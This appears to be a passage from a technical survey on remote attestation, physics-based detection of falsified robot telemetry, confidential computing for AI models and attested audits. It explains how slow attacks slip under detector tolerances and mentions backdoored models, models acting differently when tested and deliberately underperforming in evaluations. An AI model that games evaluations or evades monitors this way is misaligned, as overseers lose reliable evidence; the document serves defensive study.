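Even when attestation runs quickly, the evidence may be old by the time somebody uses it. Hsu and colleagues recommend attesting every 30 to 60 minutes, and a delivery robot can drive 2.7 kilometres in 30 minutes. Their devices also check their own TPM registers every few seconds and are supposed to report any change, but an intruder who controls the operating system could suppress that report. In *Standards-based Remote Attestation for Internet-of-Things Swarms*, Song, Vučinić and Watteyne attest small robots called DotBots as they join a swarm. Hashing 520 kilobytes took 728 to 780 milliseconds, which they consider acceptable because they expect each robot to do it only a few times in its life. This check keeps a robot with altered firmware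 from joining, but it cannot show that an admitted robot is still sound a month later.

A delivery company probably doesn't need its robots to attest one another. Each robot usually has its own mobile connection, and a single server can handle hourly attestation of 1,000 robots, which is one report every 3.6 seconds. When each robot reports directly, the operator knows which one failed, and a stolen key affects only one robot. Attestation through a tree of devices makes more sense for machines that can reach only their neighbours, such as the robots that search for oil and gas in one of SEDA's examples.

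## Experiments that check telemetry against physics

A report can arrive on time with a valid signature from approved software and still be false. Signatures and tamper-evident logs can't show whether a reading was wrong when the robot recorded it.

A verifier can also test a report against physics. A heavy robot cannot jump two metres sideways between two readings, and a motor that receives a certain current should turn by a predictable amount. Given the commands and a model of the machine, the verifier can calculate the expected sensor readings and compare them with the reported ones.

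### Adding up the differences

Suppose an arm at the depot lifts parcels into the delivery robots. Its elbow joint reports its angle ten times a second, and the controller has ordered it to turn by 2° between readings. If *y*ₜ is the angle reported at reading *t*, the model predicts

*ŷ*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + 2°

Even an honest joint will not match this exactly, because of sensor noise, friction and the weight of the parcel. The cumulative-sum test, which statisticians developed in the 1950s for factory quality control, therefore ignores differences up to a tolerance *b* and adds up the excess:

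*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + |*y*ₜ − *ŷ*ₜ| − *b*)

The sum starts at zero, and the verifier raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold *τ*. The sum shrinks whenever a difference is smaller than the tolerance *b*, so a brief disturbance soon stops affecting it. In this example, *b* is 0.5°, *τ* is 2.0°, the joint starts at 30°, and someone begins to falsify its angle at the third reading.

| Reading | Predicted angle | Reported angle | Difference | Cumulative sum |
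|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.0° | 32.2° | 0.2° | 0 |
| 2 | 34.2° | 34.5° | 0.3° | 0 |
| 3 | 36.5° | 37.9° | 1.4° | 0.9° |
| 4 | 39.9° | 41.2° | 1.3° | 1.7° |
| 5 | 43.2° | 44.4° | 1.2° | 2.4° (alarm) |

A more patient attacker could add only 0.4° to each movement. Every difference is then 0.4°, less than the tolerance, so the sum stays at zero however long the attack lasts. After five seconds, the reported angle is 20° ahead of the true one. A controller relying on it would stop the joint 20° too early, leaving a gripper one metre from the elbow about 35 centimetres from its target.

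The verifier could catch this by running the model forward from the starting angle without correcting it after each report. The differences would be 0.4°, 0.8°, 1.2° and 1.6°, and the alarm would sound at the fourth reading. But the model's own errors would build up too. A joint with accurate reports that turned by 1.9° instead of 2° would set off the alarm after 1.1 seconds. Designers therefore restart the model from the reported state at intervals, which gives a patient attacker another chance each time.

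### Missed errors and false alarms

The verifier can also lower the tolerance to 0.3°. The patient attacker's error then adds 0.1° to the sum at each reading and triggers an alarm at the 21st. But if cold grease makes a joint lag by 0.35° at every reading, it triggers an alarm at the 41st even without an attack. Raising the threshold to 4° would delay that false alarm, but it would also delay detection of the large error in the table by three readings, if that error continued at 1.2°. The tolerance determines how large an error can go unnoticed forever, while the threshold mainly determines how long the verifier takes to notice a larger one.

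Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, tested a related method on eleven combinations of vehicle and control software, six of them simulated. They called the expected relationships between a vehicle's commands, state and movement "control invariants". To find them, they recorded a set of trips and used a program to fit standard equations for that type of vehicle, such as a four-rotor drone, to the recordings. The fitted values reflect properties such as weight and controller settings. For one drone, the fitted equations stopped improving after about five flights.

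During a trip, Choi and colleagues' monitor predicts the vehicle's movement for a short period, averages the squared differences between the predictions and the sensor readings, and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. At the end of the period, it restarts the model from the vehicle's measured state. For one drone's roll (sideways tilt), the period was 2.6 seconds. The paper gives the threshold as 91 degrees, but the published algorithm averages squared errors, so a steady error of up to about 9.5 degrees, the square root of 91, would apparently pass.

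The monitor raised no false alarm in 20 ordinary trips per vehicle. It detected every attack in another 20 trips per vehicle, after 0.2 seconds on average, and slowed the control software by less than 2.3%. In separate trials on a real drone and a real ground rover, the delay depended on the attack:

| Attack | Vehicle | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|
| False readings from the motion sensor | Drone | 0.1 s |
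| False signal to one motor | Drone | 0.1 s |
| Altered controller setting | Drone | 1.1 s |
| False steering signal | Rover | 0.1 s |
| False GPS position | Rover | 0.6 s |

The altered setting took longest because it needed time to affect the drone's flight.

These results are good, but they don't show that false alarms would be rare in service. Zero false alarms in 220 trips is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as about 1.4%. At that rate, a fleet making 1,000 deliveries a day would have about 14 false alarms daily. The attacks were also easy to detect, since even the mildest random disturbance of the drone's roll ranged up to 36 degrees in either direction. This probably explains why the monitor missed attacks only when the researchers set the threshold very high.

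Weather and cargo complicate the choice of threshold. In a test with a sharp turn, the drone's prediction error stayed small in winds below 25 metres per second but rose considerably at 30. A model fitted to a drone also predicted badly when that drone ran different control software. A delivery robot's weight changes with every parcel, so its operator might need several models, as Choi and colleagues suggest for vehicles with varying loads.

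### Protecting the check from the controller

The monitor in these experiments was part of the vehicle's control program, which Choi and colleagues assumed the attacker could not reach. They also assumed that the attacker did not know at least one of three things: the vehicle's physical properties, its controller settings, or its planned movements. An intruder who has taken over the robot's main computer can learn all three and switch the monitor off.

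In *Janus*, Longari, Jannone and colleagues protect the check by running it in a TEE on the same microcontroller that drives a factory arm. The position and current sensors send their readings directly to the TEE, which compares the torque the motors produce with the torque the movement should require. If the difference is too large, the TEE stops the arm. One check took 1.4 milliseconds on a development board.

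The method was tested on a simulated arm with two one-metre links, using four paths and three versions of the alarm signal. In 24 runs, the attacker suddenly shifted the position signal by a fixed amount. The detector caught every attack within 0.07 seconds, before the arm strayed more than 2.3 millimetres. In another 24 runs, the shift grew steadily, and the detector missed 14 of the attacks. In the worst of these, the arm ended up 28 centimetres off its path without an alarm.

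Longari and colleagues argue that slow attacks pose little danger of physical damage, though they could spoil a product. That seems optimistic for an arm that works beside people, because 28 centimetres could be enough to hit someone standing near its path. The detector raised no false alarms, as expected, because the researchers had set the thresholds so that none of the test paths would cause one.

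The TEE protects the check only from malware in the controller. Longari and colleagues assume that the sensors and the separate computer that plans the movements have not been compromised. If an intruder changes the plan, the arm will follow it accurately and the check will not detect the change.

### Movements that depend on the program

The checks described so far test whether a machine moves as it should, but they don't measure its program. Many factory controllers also lack the hardware for conventional attestation. *PAtt* (Ghaeini, Chan and colleagues, 2019) uses the machine's movement to carry a measurement of the controller's memory. The measurement determines small changes that the controller makes to the order of its operations. These changes don't affect the work, but each order leaves a different trace in the sensor readings, which a remote verifier can check.

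For example, an arm's task might include three pairs of movements, with the two movements in each pair possible in either order, which gives 2³, or eight, possible sequences. The verifier calculates which sequence the approved program should produce and compares it with the sensor trace. An altered program that picked a sequence at random would be right one time in eight, so the verifier would need longer sequences or repeated checks. As with SWATT, the designer also has to prevent malware from calculating the right sequence from a saved copy of the approved program.

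Ghaeini and colleagues tested physics-based checks on a real controller with a robot arm, against attackers who changed the control program or reported false sensor readings. Detection was 97% accurate. That is promising for a controller with no security chip, but may be too low for frequent checks. If 3% of checks on an uncompromised arm failed, checking it once a minute would produce about 43 false alarms a day.

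*DuAtt* (Athar, Aman and Sikdar, 2025) reduces the work of checking a program by examining the relevant parts only when the sensor readings don't match the estimate from a simple physical model, which runs frequently. In experiments on real hardware, this method reduced the verification delay by up to 37.31% compared with existing methods and detected all the tested changes to programs and outputs. However, malware that has not yet affected the machine's movement, or that keeps its effect within the tolerance, would not trigger an examination. Operators who use this method should therefore also examine the program at regular intervals.

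The check can also run on a separate computer. *Code Integrity Attestation for PLCs using Black Box Neural Network Predictions* (2021) describes small devices that read a factory controller's inputs and outputs and use a neural network to predict what the outputs should be. The devices detected all 120 code changes that had an effect. Malware in the controller cannot simply switch off a separate device, but that device needs protection too.

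Some newer work checks a machine's whole path. *TAT* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines a timed record of a robot arm's movement events with measurements from its joints, so that a verifier can compare the actual path with the intended one, whereas control-flow attestation covers only what happened inside the program. The prototype increased execution time by at most 0.14% and memory use by at most 2.30%. Yao, Zhao and colleagues report that it was effective when they altered various settings that affect motion.

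Forged reports are harder to detect when the forger understands the machine. In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Shen, Geng and colleagues (2026) found that falsified reports from a robot arm passed four detectors in 87% to 100% of trials, even though the arm's communication was secured. An alarm is still useful evidence that something is wrong. But if no alarm sounds, the verifier can conclude only that the report is consistent with the model, and a good forgery may also be consistent with it.

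### Secret movements

A verifier can make forgery harder by adding something to the machine's motion that the forger cannot predict. Suppose that before each reading, the elbow's motor controller secretly chooses at random to turn the joint 0.3° too far or 0.3° too little. The sensor readings should show these deviations in the same order. A replayed recording would instead show the deviations from an earlier random sequence.

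| Reading | Secret deviation | Honest report | Replayed report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.3° | +0.3° | +0.3° |
| 2 | −0.3° | −0.3° | +0.3° |
| 3 | −0.3° | −0.3° | −0.3° |
| 4 | +0.3° | +0.3° | −0.3° |

To compare them, the verifier reverses the sign of each reported deviation where the secret one was negative, then takes the average. The average is 0.3° for the honest report and zero for the replayed one. Over many readings, random noise also averages to nearly zero.

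This technique is known as dynamic watermarking. *A Dynamic Watermarking Technique for Matching Communication Addresses with Cars* (2025) explains it with a simple model:

*y*ₜ₊₁ = *a* *y*ₜ + *b* *u*ₜ + *w*ₜ

Here *y* is the machine's state, *u* is the command, *w* is random disturbance, and *a* and *b* are now constants that describe the machine. The motor controller adds a secret random number *e*ₜ to each planned command. In the usual version, the verifier runs two tests on the reported states. In the first, it subtracts everything the model explains, including the effect of *e*, and only the ordinary disturbance should remain. In the second, it leaves the effect of *e* in, and the variance of the remainder should be larger by exactly *b*² times the variance of *e*.

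A replayed recording can pass the second test because it contains an old secret signal of the right size, but it fails the first because subtracting the current signal doesn't remove the old one. With *b* = 1, a disturbance variance of 1 and a signal variance of 4, the variance after subtraction should be 1, but for the replay it is 1 + 4 + 4 = 9.

Smaller secret movements disturb the machine less but take longer to detect. If the noise in each reading has a standard deviation of 0.6°, the average of 100 readings, taken over ten seconds, has a standard deviation of 0.06°, so a movement of 0.3° stands out clearly. A movement of 0.03° would need 10,000 readings, or almost 17 minutes, to stand out as clearly.

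*DynaMark* (2025) addresses this by using machine learning to adjust the strength of the secret signal during operation. It detected a replay attack with full confidence within five samples in a test on a physical stepper motor. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) extends the idea to cameras. A neural network reduces each image to a short list of numbers and predicts how those numbers should change after the command the robot actually received, including the secret part. If the images keep differing from the predictions, a simple trusted controller takes over and stops the robot.

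The random numbers must stay secret, because malware that can read them can add the expected response to its forged readings. A robot maker could generate them in a protected part of the motor controller, where the main computer cannot read them. A distant verifier also needs the numbers, and *Robot Motion as a Keyed Communication Channel* (2026) notes that these methods assume access to internal control signals. *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* (2025) instead describes how to hide a signal in a robot's behaviour that an outside observer can detect. However, its purpose is to identify who owns the control software, not to check whether the robot's sensor readings are genuine.

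Secret movements that a camera can see might help against the relay attack at the apartment door. The 2025 study of cars uses them to work out which car in a camera's view is sending which messages. The door controller could similarly send robot 17 a random series of small turns over their private connection and check with a camera whether the robot outside makes them. A stranger's robot could not decrypt the instructions. But if an accomplice were watching the real robot 17 in the depot, the stranger's robot could copy its turns a moment later. The door would therefore also have to limit the delay.

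### Signing at the sensor

Software can falsify a reading only before the reading is signed. Shen and colleagues therefore propose that a trusted component at the sensor sign each reading as soon as it is taken, together with a counter that only goes up. After accepting reading 5,000, the verifier rejects any message numbered 5,000 or lower, which prevents replay. If the next message is numbered 5,004, the gap shows that three readings are missing.

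With this change, the verifier would no longer have to trust the robot's operating system for the content of the readings. But the counter shows only the order of the readings, not when the sensor took them, so malware could hold them all back for ten minutes and then forward them in order. Including a fresh nonce from the verifier at regular intervals would limit this delay. The verifier also needs to know that the signing key belongs to a sensor on this robot, and that nobody has moved the sensor to another one. With cameras, the robot usually compresses the video before sending it, and a signature over the original images will not match the compressed ones, so the trusted component would have to do the compression too.

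An attacker can deceive even a perfectly protected sensor from outside, so that it works as designed but puts a valid signature on a false reading. Choi and colleagues list several ways other researchers have done this. Sound can disturb gyroscopes and accelerometers, an altered pattern on the ground can mislead the downward-facing camera that a drone uses to judge its movement, and magnetic fields can falsify a car's wheel-speed readings. GPS is especially exposed. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues, 2025) reports that a drone will accept a false signal that is only slightly stronger than the real one.

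### A second sensor and an outside camera

Model-based checks are most useful against these attacks when they compare sensors that work on different principles. For example, a delivery robot can measure distance both with GPS and by counting wheel turns, and a false radio signal affects only the GPS reading. A second GPS receiver would add much less, because one transmitter could spoof both.

*Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots* (2017) uses such overlaps to distinguish two kinds of attack. If sensors give different positions, someone may be spoofing one of them. If the sensors agree but show a movement the controller didn't order, the problem is probably in the motors or the commands reaching them. When two sensors disagree, the verifier can't tell from them alone which one is wrong. With a third, it can go with the majority, as long as the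 attacker can spoof only one.

The second sensor's own errors limit what it can detect. If wheel slip makes the robot's distance count uncertain by 2%, the uncertainty reaches 10 metres after 500 metres of travel. Someone could gradually shift the GPS position by that much without exceeding the tolerance. The robot could correct the count whenever its camera recognised a known landmark.

Some combinations of sensors also have blind spots. *Secure Trajectory Planning Against Undetectable Spoofing Attacks* (2019) analyses a robot with satellite positioning and a sensor that measures radio signal strength. Signal strength depends on the distance to the transmitter, so a different route produces the expected readings if it matches the planned route's distance at every moment. An attacker who diverts the robot along such a route and falsifies its satellite position can avoid detection. In one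 case the paper covers, the robot is secure if it drives in a straight line at top speed. If it drives more slowly, the attacker can use the remaining speed to move it sideways. A delivery robot can rarely drive at top speed on a pavement, so it would do better with a third sensor.

A robot's sensors all share its power supply, wiring and usually its main computer. A camera on an apartment building the robot visits shares none of these. If the building's owner controls the camera, neither malware on the robot nor a dishonest robot operator can edit the camera's images. When the robot reports that it arrived at 12:07 and opened its lid once, the owner can check the report against the camera's recording.

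The camera also needs an accurate clock and a protected recording to be trustworthy. Darkness, glare or a parked van can block its view, and it can confirm only what happens in front of it. Several cameras along a route would confirm that the robot passed each of them at the reported time. The verifier can use the robot's top speed to calculate how far it could have gone between two cameras. If a robot with a top speed of 1.5 metres per second takes 300 seconds to get between cameras 300 metres apart, it could have travelled up to 450 metres, including a detour of up to 150 metres that neither camera would have recorded.

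## Attestation of AI models

A delivery robot with accurate sensors and motors that follow every command can still drive into danger if the neural network that interprets its camera images makes a mistake. To judge the robot, a verifier needs to know which network it runs. The same applies to chatbots and AI agents that companies run on rented servers.

A network's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Many models can share the program that applies the weights to an input, so a hash of that program doesn't identify the model.

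### What a verifier can measure

Suppose the robot runs a small network itself but sends harder questions, such as how to get past roadworks, to a large language model on a rented server. Several things on that server affect the answer.

| Component | What it does | What could happen if nobody measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights file | Determines how the model responds | Someone swaps in another model or an altered copy |
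| Tokenizer | Turns text into numbers for the model | The right model receives the wrong numbers |
| Serving code | Passes requests to the model and returns its answers | The code changes answers or copies requests |
| System prompt | Gives the model the operator's standing instructions | The right model works under different instructions |
| TEE | Isolates the serving code from the cloud company's software | The cloud company reads or alters the data |
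| GPU and its firmware | Do most of the arithmetic | Altered firmware leaks data or changes results |

A hash of a model's weights changes completely if any weight changes. Developers often round the weights to save memory, a process called quantization. The quantized model may behave almost the same as the original, but a verifier can't tell from the two hashes that the models are related.

The system prompt can matter as much as the weights. For example, deleting an instruction to wait for a person's approval before the robot crosses a road makes the robot more dangerous without changing the weights. The measurement of the server's disk image covers any prompt stored in it. If the prompt includes the date or a customer's name, its hash changes whenever they do, so the operator could hash the fixed text and report the rest as ordinary values, as *TrustMee* does with its policy file.

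GPU firmware is a weak point on some small computers. *FAARM* (Hasan, 2025) describes MOLE, an attack on Arm's Mali GPUs. The operating system loads the firmware for a controller inside these GPUs, and nothing checks the firmware's signature. An intruder who controls the operating system can install firmware that changes a neural network's results while everything else looks normal. Hasan proposes a signature check in a more privileged part of the processor, but has tested it only in emulation.

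### From a request to the release of keys

The developer of the large model may allow it on a rented server only if the cloud company can't copy the weights. The developer therefore encrypts the weights and gives the key only to a machine that passes attestation. Asad, McClurg and Andrade (2026), in *C8s*, describe a design for clusters of servers in which a key service, itself attested, makes this decision. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, explain how an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU produce joint evidence. Combining the two designs gives roughly this sequence:

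1. The cloud company's software starts a protected virtual machine and assigns a GPU to it. The processor's trusted code measures the virtual machine's image.
2. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on keys for an encrypted connection. The GPU supplies a signed report of its firmware and settings, including whether its confidential mode is on.
3. The virtual machine generates a key pair and asks the key service for the weights key. The service replies with a nonce.
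4. The virtual machine hashes the nonce, its public key and the GPU's report together and asks the processor to include the result in a report of its own. The processor adds the image's measurement and an authentication code.
5. A small Intel enclave checks the code and signs the report, which turns it into a quote.
6. The key service checks both manufacturers' signatures, the nonce and the measurements. It also recomputes the hash from step 4 to confirm that the quote refers to this GPU report.
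7. The service encrypts the weights key with the virtual machine's public key. The virtual machine decrypts the weights, compares their hash with the approved one, and loads them onto the GPU.

The hash in step 4 prevents the cloud company from combining a quote from one machine with a GPU report from another, if the quote is genuine. Researchers who could forge Intel quotes passed off a GPU in a different computer as their own.

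C8s is designed to withstand attacks from the software that runs virtual machines, but not hardware attacks by whoever houses the server. As Asad and colleagues acknowledge, the same cloud company usually controls both the software and the server, so the developer still has to trust it not to tamper with the hardware. A flaw in the serving code could also leak the weights from inside the TEE.

After the exchange, the developer can conclude that the key went to a protected machine with approved software and an approved GPU. To verify that this same machine is answering its requests, the robot also has to check the evidence and tie it to its own connection, a step that several private AI services got wrong.

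### What confidential mode costs

In confidential mode, the server encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs, and among the GPUs. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the effect on performance by running the same workloads on a server with eight B200 GPUs with confidential mode on and off.

| Workload | Slowdown |
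|---|---|
| Text generation on one GPU, well configured | Under 1% |
| A model with 229 billion weights on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| The same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
| Text generation with unsuitable software or settings | 30–40% |

The large slowdowns come mainly from how the processor sends tasks to the GPU. Sending one task took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. A simulated text-generation step with 181 separate tasks took 2.4 times as long with protection. When the software recorded all the tasks in advance and sent them as one batch, the step took only 4% longer. Training is harder to speed up because the GPUs have to encrypt the data they constantly exchange.

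Asad and Grunseid work for a company that sells confidential computing, and they didn't measure how long attestation or starting a protected machine takes. Still, they ran each comparison on the same hardware and reported the bad configurations along with the good ones. For an operator with a suitable setup, speed is probably little reason to avoid confidential mode.

### Where a model and its answers came from

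A hash of a model's weights identifies the model but does not show where it came from. PAL\*M adds this information by running an operation, such as training a model, rounding its weights, testing it or using it to answer a question, inside a protected virtual machine. Measured software in that machine hashes the operation's inputs and outputs, and the quote includes these hashes. For a rounded model, the quote would link the new weights to the original weights and the rounding method. A verifier can combine several quotes, for instance to link a training dataset to a model and that model to an answer.

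Training data is often too large for protected memory and stays on an ordinary disk, where the cloud company could change it after an initial check. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record when the training program reads it. But training programs commonly read records in random order, and a TPM-style chain of hashes would give a different result for each order. PAL\*M multiplies the hashes instead:

dataset hash = h(*d*₁, 1) × h(*d*₂, 2) × … × h(*d*ₙ, *n*) mod *q*

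Here *dᵢ* is record *i* and *q* is a large prime number. As a toy example, let *q* be 101 and let three records have the hashes 7, 12 and 5. Their product is 420 in any order, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 101. If the cloud company's software swaps records 1 and 2 when the program requests them, the program hashes different pairs of record and number. The first two hashes might become 9 and 31, which would change the remainder to 82. The prototype uses a 2,048-bit prime so that nobody can feasibly find a false set of records with the right product.

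Chantasantitam and colleagues timed each operation with and without these measurements. In the first three rows here, the data stayed on disk.

| Operation | Without measurement | With measurement | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2, a small language model | 401 min | 425 min | 6% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 258 min | 262 min | 1% |
| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 13% |
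| One answer from Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |
| A session of 50 questions to Llama-3.1-8B | 227 s | 256 s | 13% |

The paper gives lower percentages because it divides the extra time by the total time, so an answer that took three times as long has an "overhead" of 66%.

Hashing the 15-gigabyte model took about 27 seconds, which was most of the extra time for a single answer. A server that hashed the weights once and kept them in protected memory could produce thousands of answers without hashing them again. At the same speed, hashing a model with 229 billion weights, stored at four bits each, would take about three and a half minutes each time the server started.

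Chantasantitam and colleagues also used Tamarin, a program for analysing protocols, to prove that the scheme meets its security goals. Their proof treats the processor and GPU as a single trusted unit, and they exclude physical attacks such as swapping the GPU. PAL\*M's record of an answer covers the question, the model, the tokenizer and the answer. It has no separate entry for the system prompt, so an operator would have to include the prompt in the question or the measured image.

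### Networks on the robot itself

A robot has to run some networks on board because it can't wait for a distant server when someone steps in front of it. Small boards have TEEs too, but their protected memory may be only tens of kilobytes, too little for most networks.

*VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) keeps the network and its code in ordinary memory and uses a small amount of protected code to lock that memory while the network runs. The locked program can read the camera without going through the board's other software. VECODI then produces a proof of execution, as in APEX, showing that the approved code read the sensor, ran the approved model and produced the reported result. The verifier doesn't need to see the image. The model's owner can also limit how often the network runs, which makes it harder for a thief to copy the model by querying it many times.

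On a commercial development board, the protection added 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%. These figures imply that the whole operation took about 1.2 seconds. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 1.8 metres in that time. A board this slow could check whether a parcel is in the compartment, but it shouldn't control braking. Kiri and colleagues assume that the protected code has no flaws and that nobody tampers with the chip's operation. The proof also can't distinguish a real parcel from a photograph of one held in front of the lens.

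Larger robots often have a GPU, and their software may switch between several neural networks. *WarpGuard* gives the example of an attacker who makes the robot run another approved network instead of its obstacle detector. If the substitute reports "no obstacle" for most images, the robot may drive into someone, even though the software on the CPU and GPU is approved and follows legitimate execution paths.

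To detect this, WarpGuard records where in the main program each GPU task started and which GPU program it used. A policy lists the GPU programs allowed at each point, along with settings such as the number of parallel threads. WarpGuard also records the paths the GPU programs take. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, but groups of 32 normally execute the same instruction together, so one entry can cover a group. In tests on an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer suited to robots, WarpGuard detected a known attack that hijacks a running GPU program. The overhead across eight neural-network workloads was moderate.

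WarpGuard relies on the operating system and the GPU driver being uncompromised. Its GPU log stays in GPU memory until the system copies it out, so an attacker might be able to alter recent entries. More fundamentally, WarpGuard identifies a GPU program by its instructions, not by the weights it processes. Two networks with the same structure can use the same instructions with different weights, so an attacker who replaced only the weights would probably pass WarpGuard's checks. The robot therefore needs a separate measurement of the weights file.

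### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle AI requests that are too demanding for its phones and computers. In the original description, *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises that nobody but the user, not even Apple's staff, can see a request, and that the servers delete it after answering.

Users' devices enforce part of this promise. Apple records the measurements of every production release in a public log whose entries can't be removed without detection. Before sending a request, a phone checks that the servers' attested measurements match a release in the log. It then encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it. If an Apple engineer installed a version of the server software that copied requests, phones would not send requests to that server unless the version appeared in the log.

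Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software, so outsiders may not be able to inspect it immediately. A harmful release could handle requests during that time, although the log would preserve evidence of it. Apple also lets researchers examine a simulated server and pays rewards for important findings.

The log covers software, so Apple protects the hardware in other ways. It photographs the components of each server in high resolution before sealing the case and switching on a tamper sensor. An outside observer monitors the checks when the server reaches the data centre. Each request arrives through another company's relay, which hides the sender's network address, and only a small group of servers can decrypt it. Someone who broke into one server would therefore get a small share of the requests and couldn't easily target a particular user.

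In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the new servers use Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, add that the GPUs are Blackwell models and that the software beneath the protected virtual machines is open source. Apple still decides which software its devices trust.

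Apple can't control Google's buildings as it does its own, so it keeps a tamper-evident list of every Google machine in the service. For components that could leak user data, attestation also relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so a stolen Intel key should not be enough to impersonate a server. Not all the protections were in place at the announcement, and Apple planned to phase them in during a summer preview. For Apple's *SOC 3* (2026), Ernst & Young examined how Apple sets up the servers, but the period examined ended in April, before the expansion.

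The service has also had a serious flaw in approved software. According to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), a program that prepares each server did not properly check where it was putting the downloaded files it unpacked. In Apple's simulated server, the researcher used the flaw to send telemetry, including telemetry about AI requests, to an outside machine. Apple paid a $150,000 reward. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) names the release with the fix and includes Apple's summary that an attacker with a privileged position on the network might be able to leak sensitive information.

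The vulnerable program was part of a release Apple had approved, so a server running it could have sent measurements that matched the log, and phones would have trusted the server. But Apple's openness also helped correct the problem, since the researcher found it with tools and code that Apple had published.

### The right weights can still be dangerous

Like approved software, an approved model can have hidden flaws, but the model's flaws are harder to find because nobody can read a weights file the way a programmer reads code.

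An attested model may still contain a backdoor, which makes it misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. Suppose an employee of the network's developer adds training images in which people wearing a certain badge are labelled as empty pavement. The trained network detects pedestrians well unless they wear the badge. The developer tests it on ordinary images, approves it and publishes its hash, so every robot that loads it passes attestation. PAL\*M could prove which dataset produced the model, which would help investigators trace affected robots once somebody found the images. The proof wouldn't show that anyone had examined the data beforehand.

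A model without a backdoor can also fail on inputs that its developer never tried. If all the training images show dry streets, the network may misclassify snow as an obstacle or fail to detect a kerb beneath it, even though its weights have not changed.

A language model may give different answers to the same input, even a familiar one, because the serving code usually picks each word partly at random. A model whose measurements haven't changed can therefore give a safe answer one day and an unsafe one the next. A model may also have learned to behave unsafely in ordinary situations, such as by following a stranger's instruction to open the lid. A matching hash shows only that the model is the one somebody approved, so the assurance it provides depends on how well they examined the model.

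### Attesting a test result

If a developer tests one model and deploys another, the test results are weak evidence of how the deployed model behaves. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to prevent such a swap when the developer wants to keep the weights secret and the auditor wants to do the same with the test questions.

Both parties first check that a TEE is running approved software, then encrypt their files so that only this TEE can read them. The TEE runs the tests, and its quote contains the result and hashes of the model, test code and test data. A public log stores the quote. When a user later contacts the model in another TEE, the evidence shows that the model's hash matches the one in the log. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such evidence in court to prove that the model in control at the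 time of an accident had undergone the correct audit.

This prevents the developer from inventing a score, switching models after the test, or training the model on the auditor's secret questions. Anyone who trusts the TEE and the auditor no longer has to take the developer's word for the result.

Schnabl and colleagues tested their prototype with a quantized version of Llama-3.1-8B in an enclave without a GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an ordinary GPU. The paper's introduction gives a ratio of 21.7, which matches the cost on an ordinary processor without an enclave. They expected a GPU in confidential mode to reduce the ratio to about five. Later measurements on H100 and Blackwell GPUs suggest that the extra cost can be much lower than that.

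Rounding caused a more lasting problem. The rounded model answered 51.4% of the MMLU questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the unrounded model on a GPU. The design allows a developer to audit a rounded model and deploy the original, with a quote that proves how the two are related. But that doesn't show that they behave alike, and here their scores differed by 7.5 percentage points. A cautious verifier should accept a score only for the exact model that was tested.

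An attested result also covers only the tests the auditor chose. In the prototype's safety test, the model produced toxic answers to 12 of 500 prompts (2.4%). If those prompts were a random sample of what users send, the true rate could plausibly lie between 1.4% and 4.1%. But real users may send quite different prompts, and the operator may add a system prompt that wasn't part of the test.

A test of this size will usually miss rare failures. If one prompt in 100,000 contains a backdoor's trigger, the chance that 500 random prompts include it is about 0.5%. A model might also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, in which case the quote would accurately record a misleading score. Schnabl and colleagues cite research on models that deliberately perform badly in evaluations.

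### Records of what a model does

Tests can't cover every situation a model will be used in, so its operator also needs telemetry from actual use. For an AI system, this means the inputs it receives, the outputs it produces and its tool calls (requests to other software to take actions such as sending a message or running a program). If the robot's language model can unlock the lid, a useful log entry would include the time, the hashes of the model and system prompt, the request that led to the tool call, and whether the lid actually opened. The tamper-evident logs described earlier can protect these entries.

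Tool calls are especially important for agents, which may take hundreds of actions without a person watching. In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, published an investigation of how OpenAI agents behaved during a break-in the month before.

Detailed records conflict with privacy, because people ask chatbots about their health and a delivery robot films everyone it passes. To protect privacy, Apple left general-purpose logging out of Private Cloud Compute. Only metrics and log entries of types that Apple specified and reviewed in advance can leave a server, and engineers can't log in remotely. If the model gives someone a harmful answer, Apple has no copy of the conversation to examine. The attack on the simulated server shows why even limited telemetry needs protection.

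Confidential computing can also restrict technical records. Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's tools for tracing GPU programs switch off in confidential mode because detailed timing could reveal protected data. An operator trying to find out why a model has become slow or unreliable therefore has less information.

Hashes offer a partial solution. In *Attestable Audits*, the user receives a signed statement that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the test result. The user can keep the conversation private, or show it to a regulator with the statement to prove that nobody has edited it. The operator could log only the hash of the conversation. But if the text is short and predictable, anyone with the log could hash likely sentences until one matched, so the software should add a secret random number before hashing.

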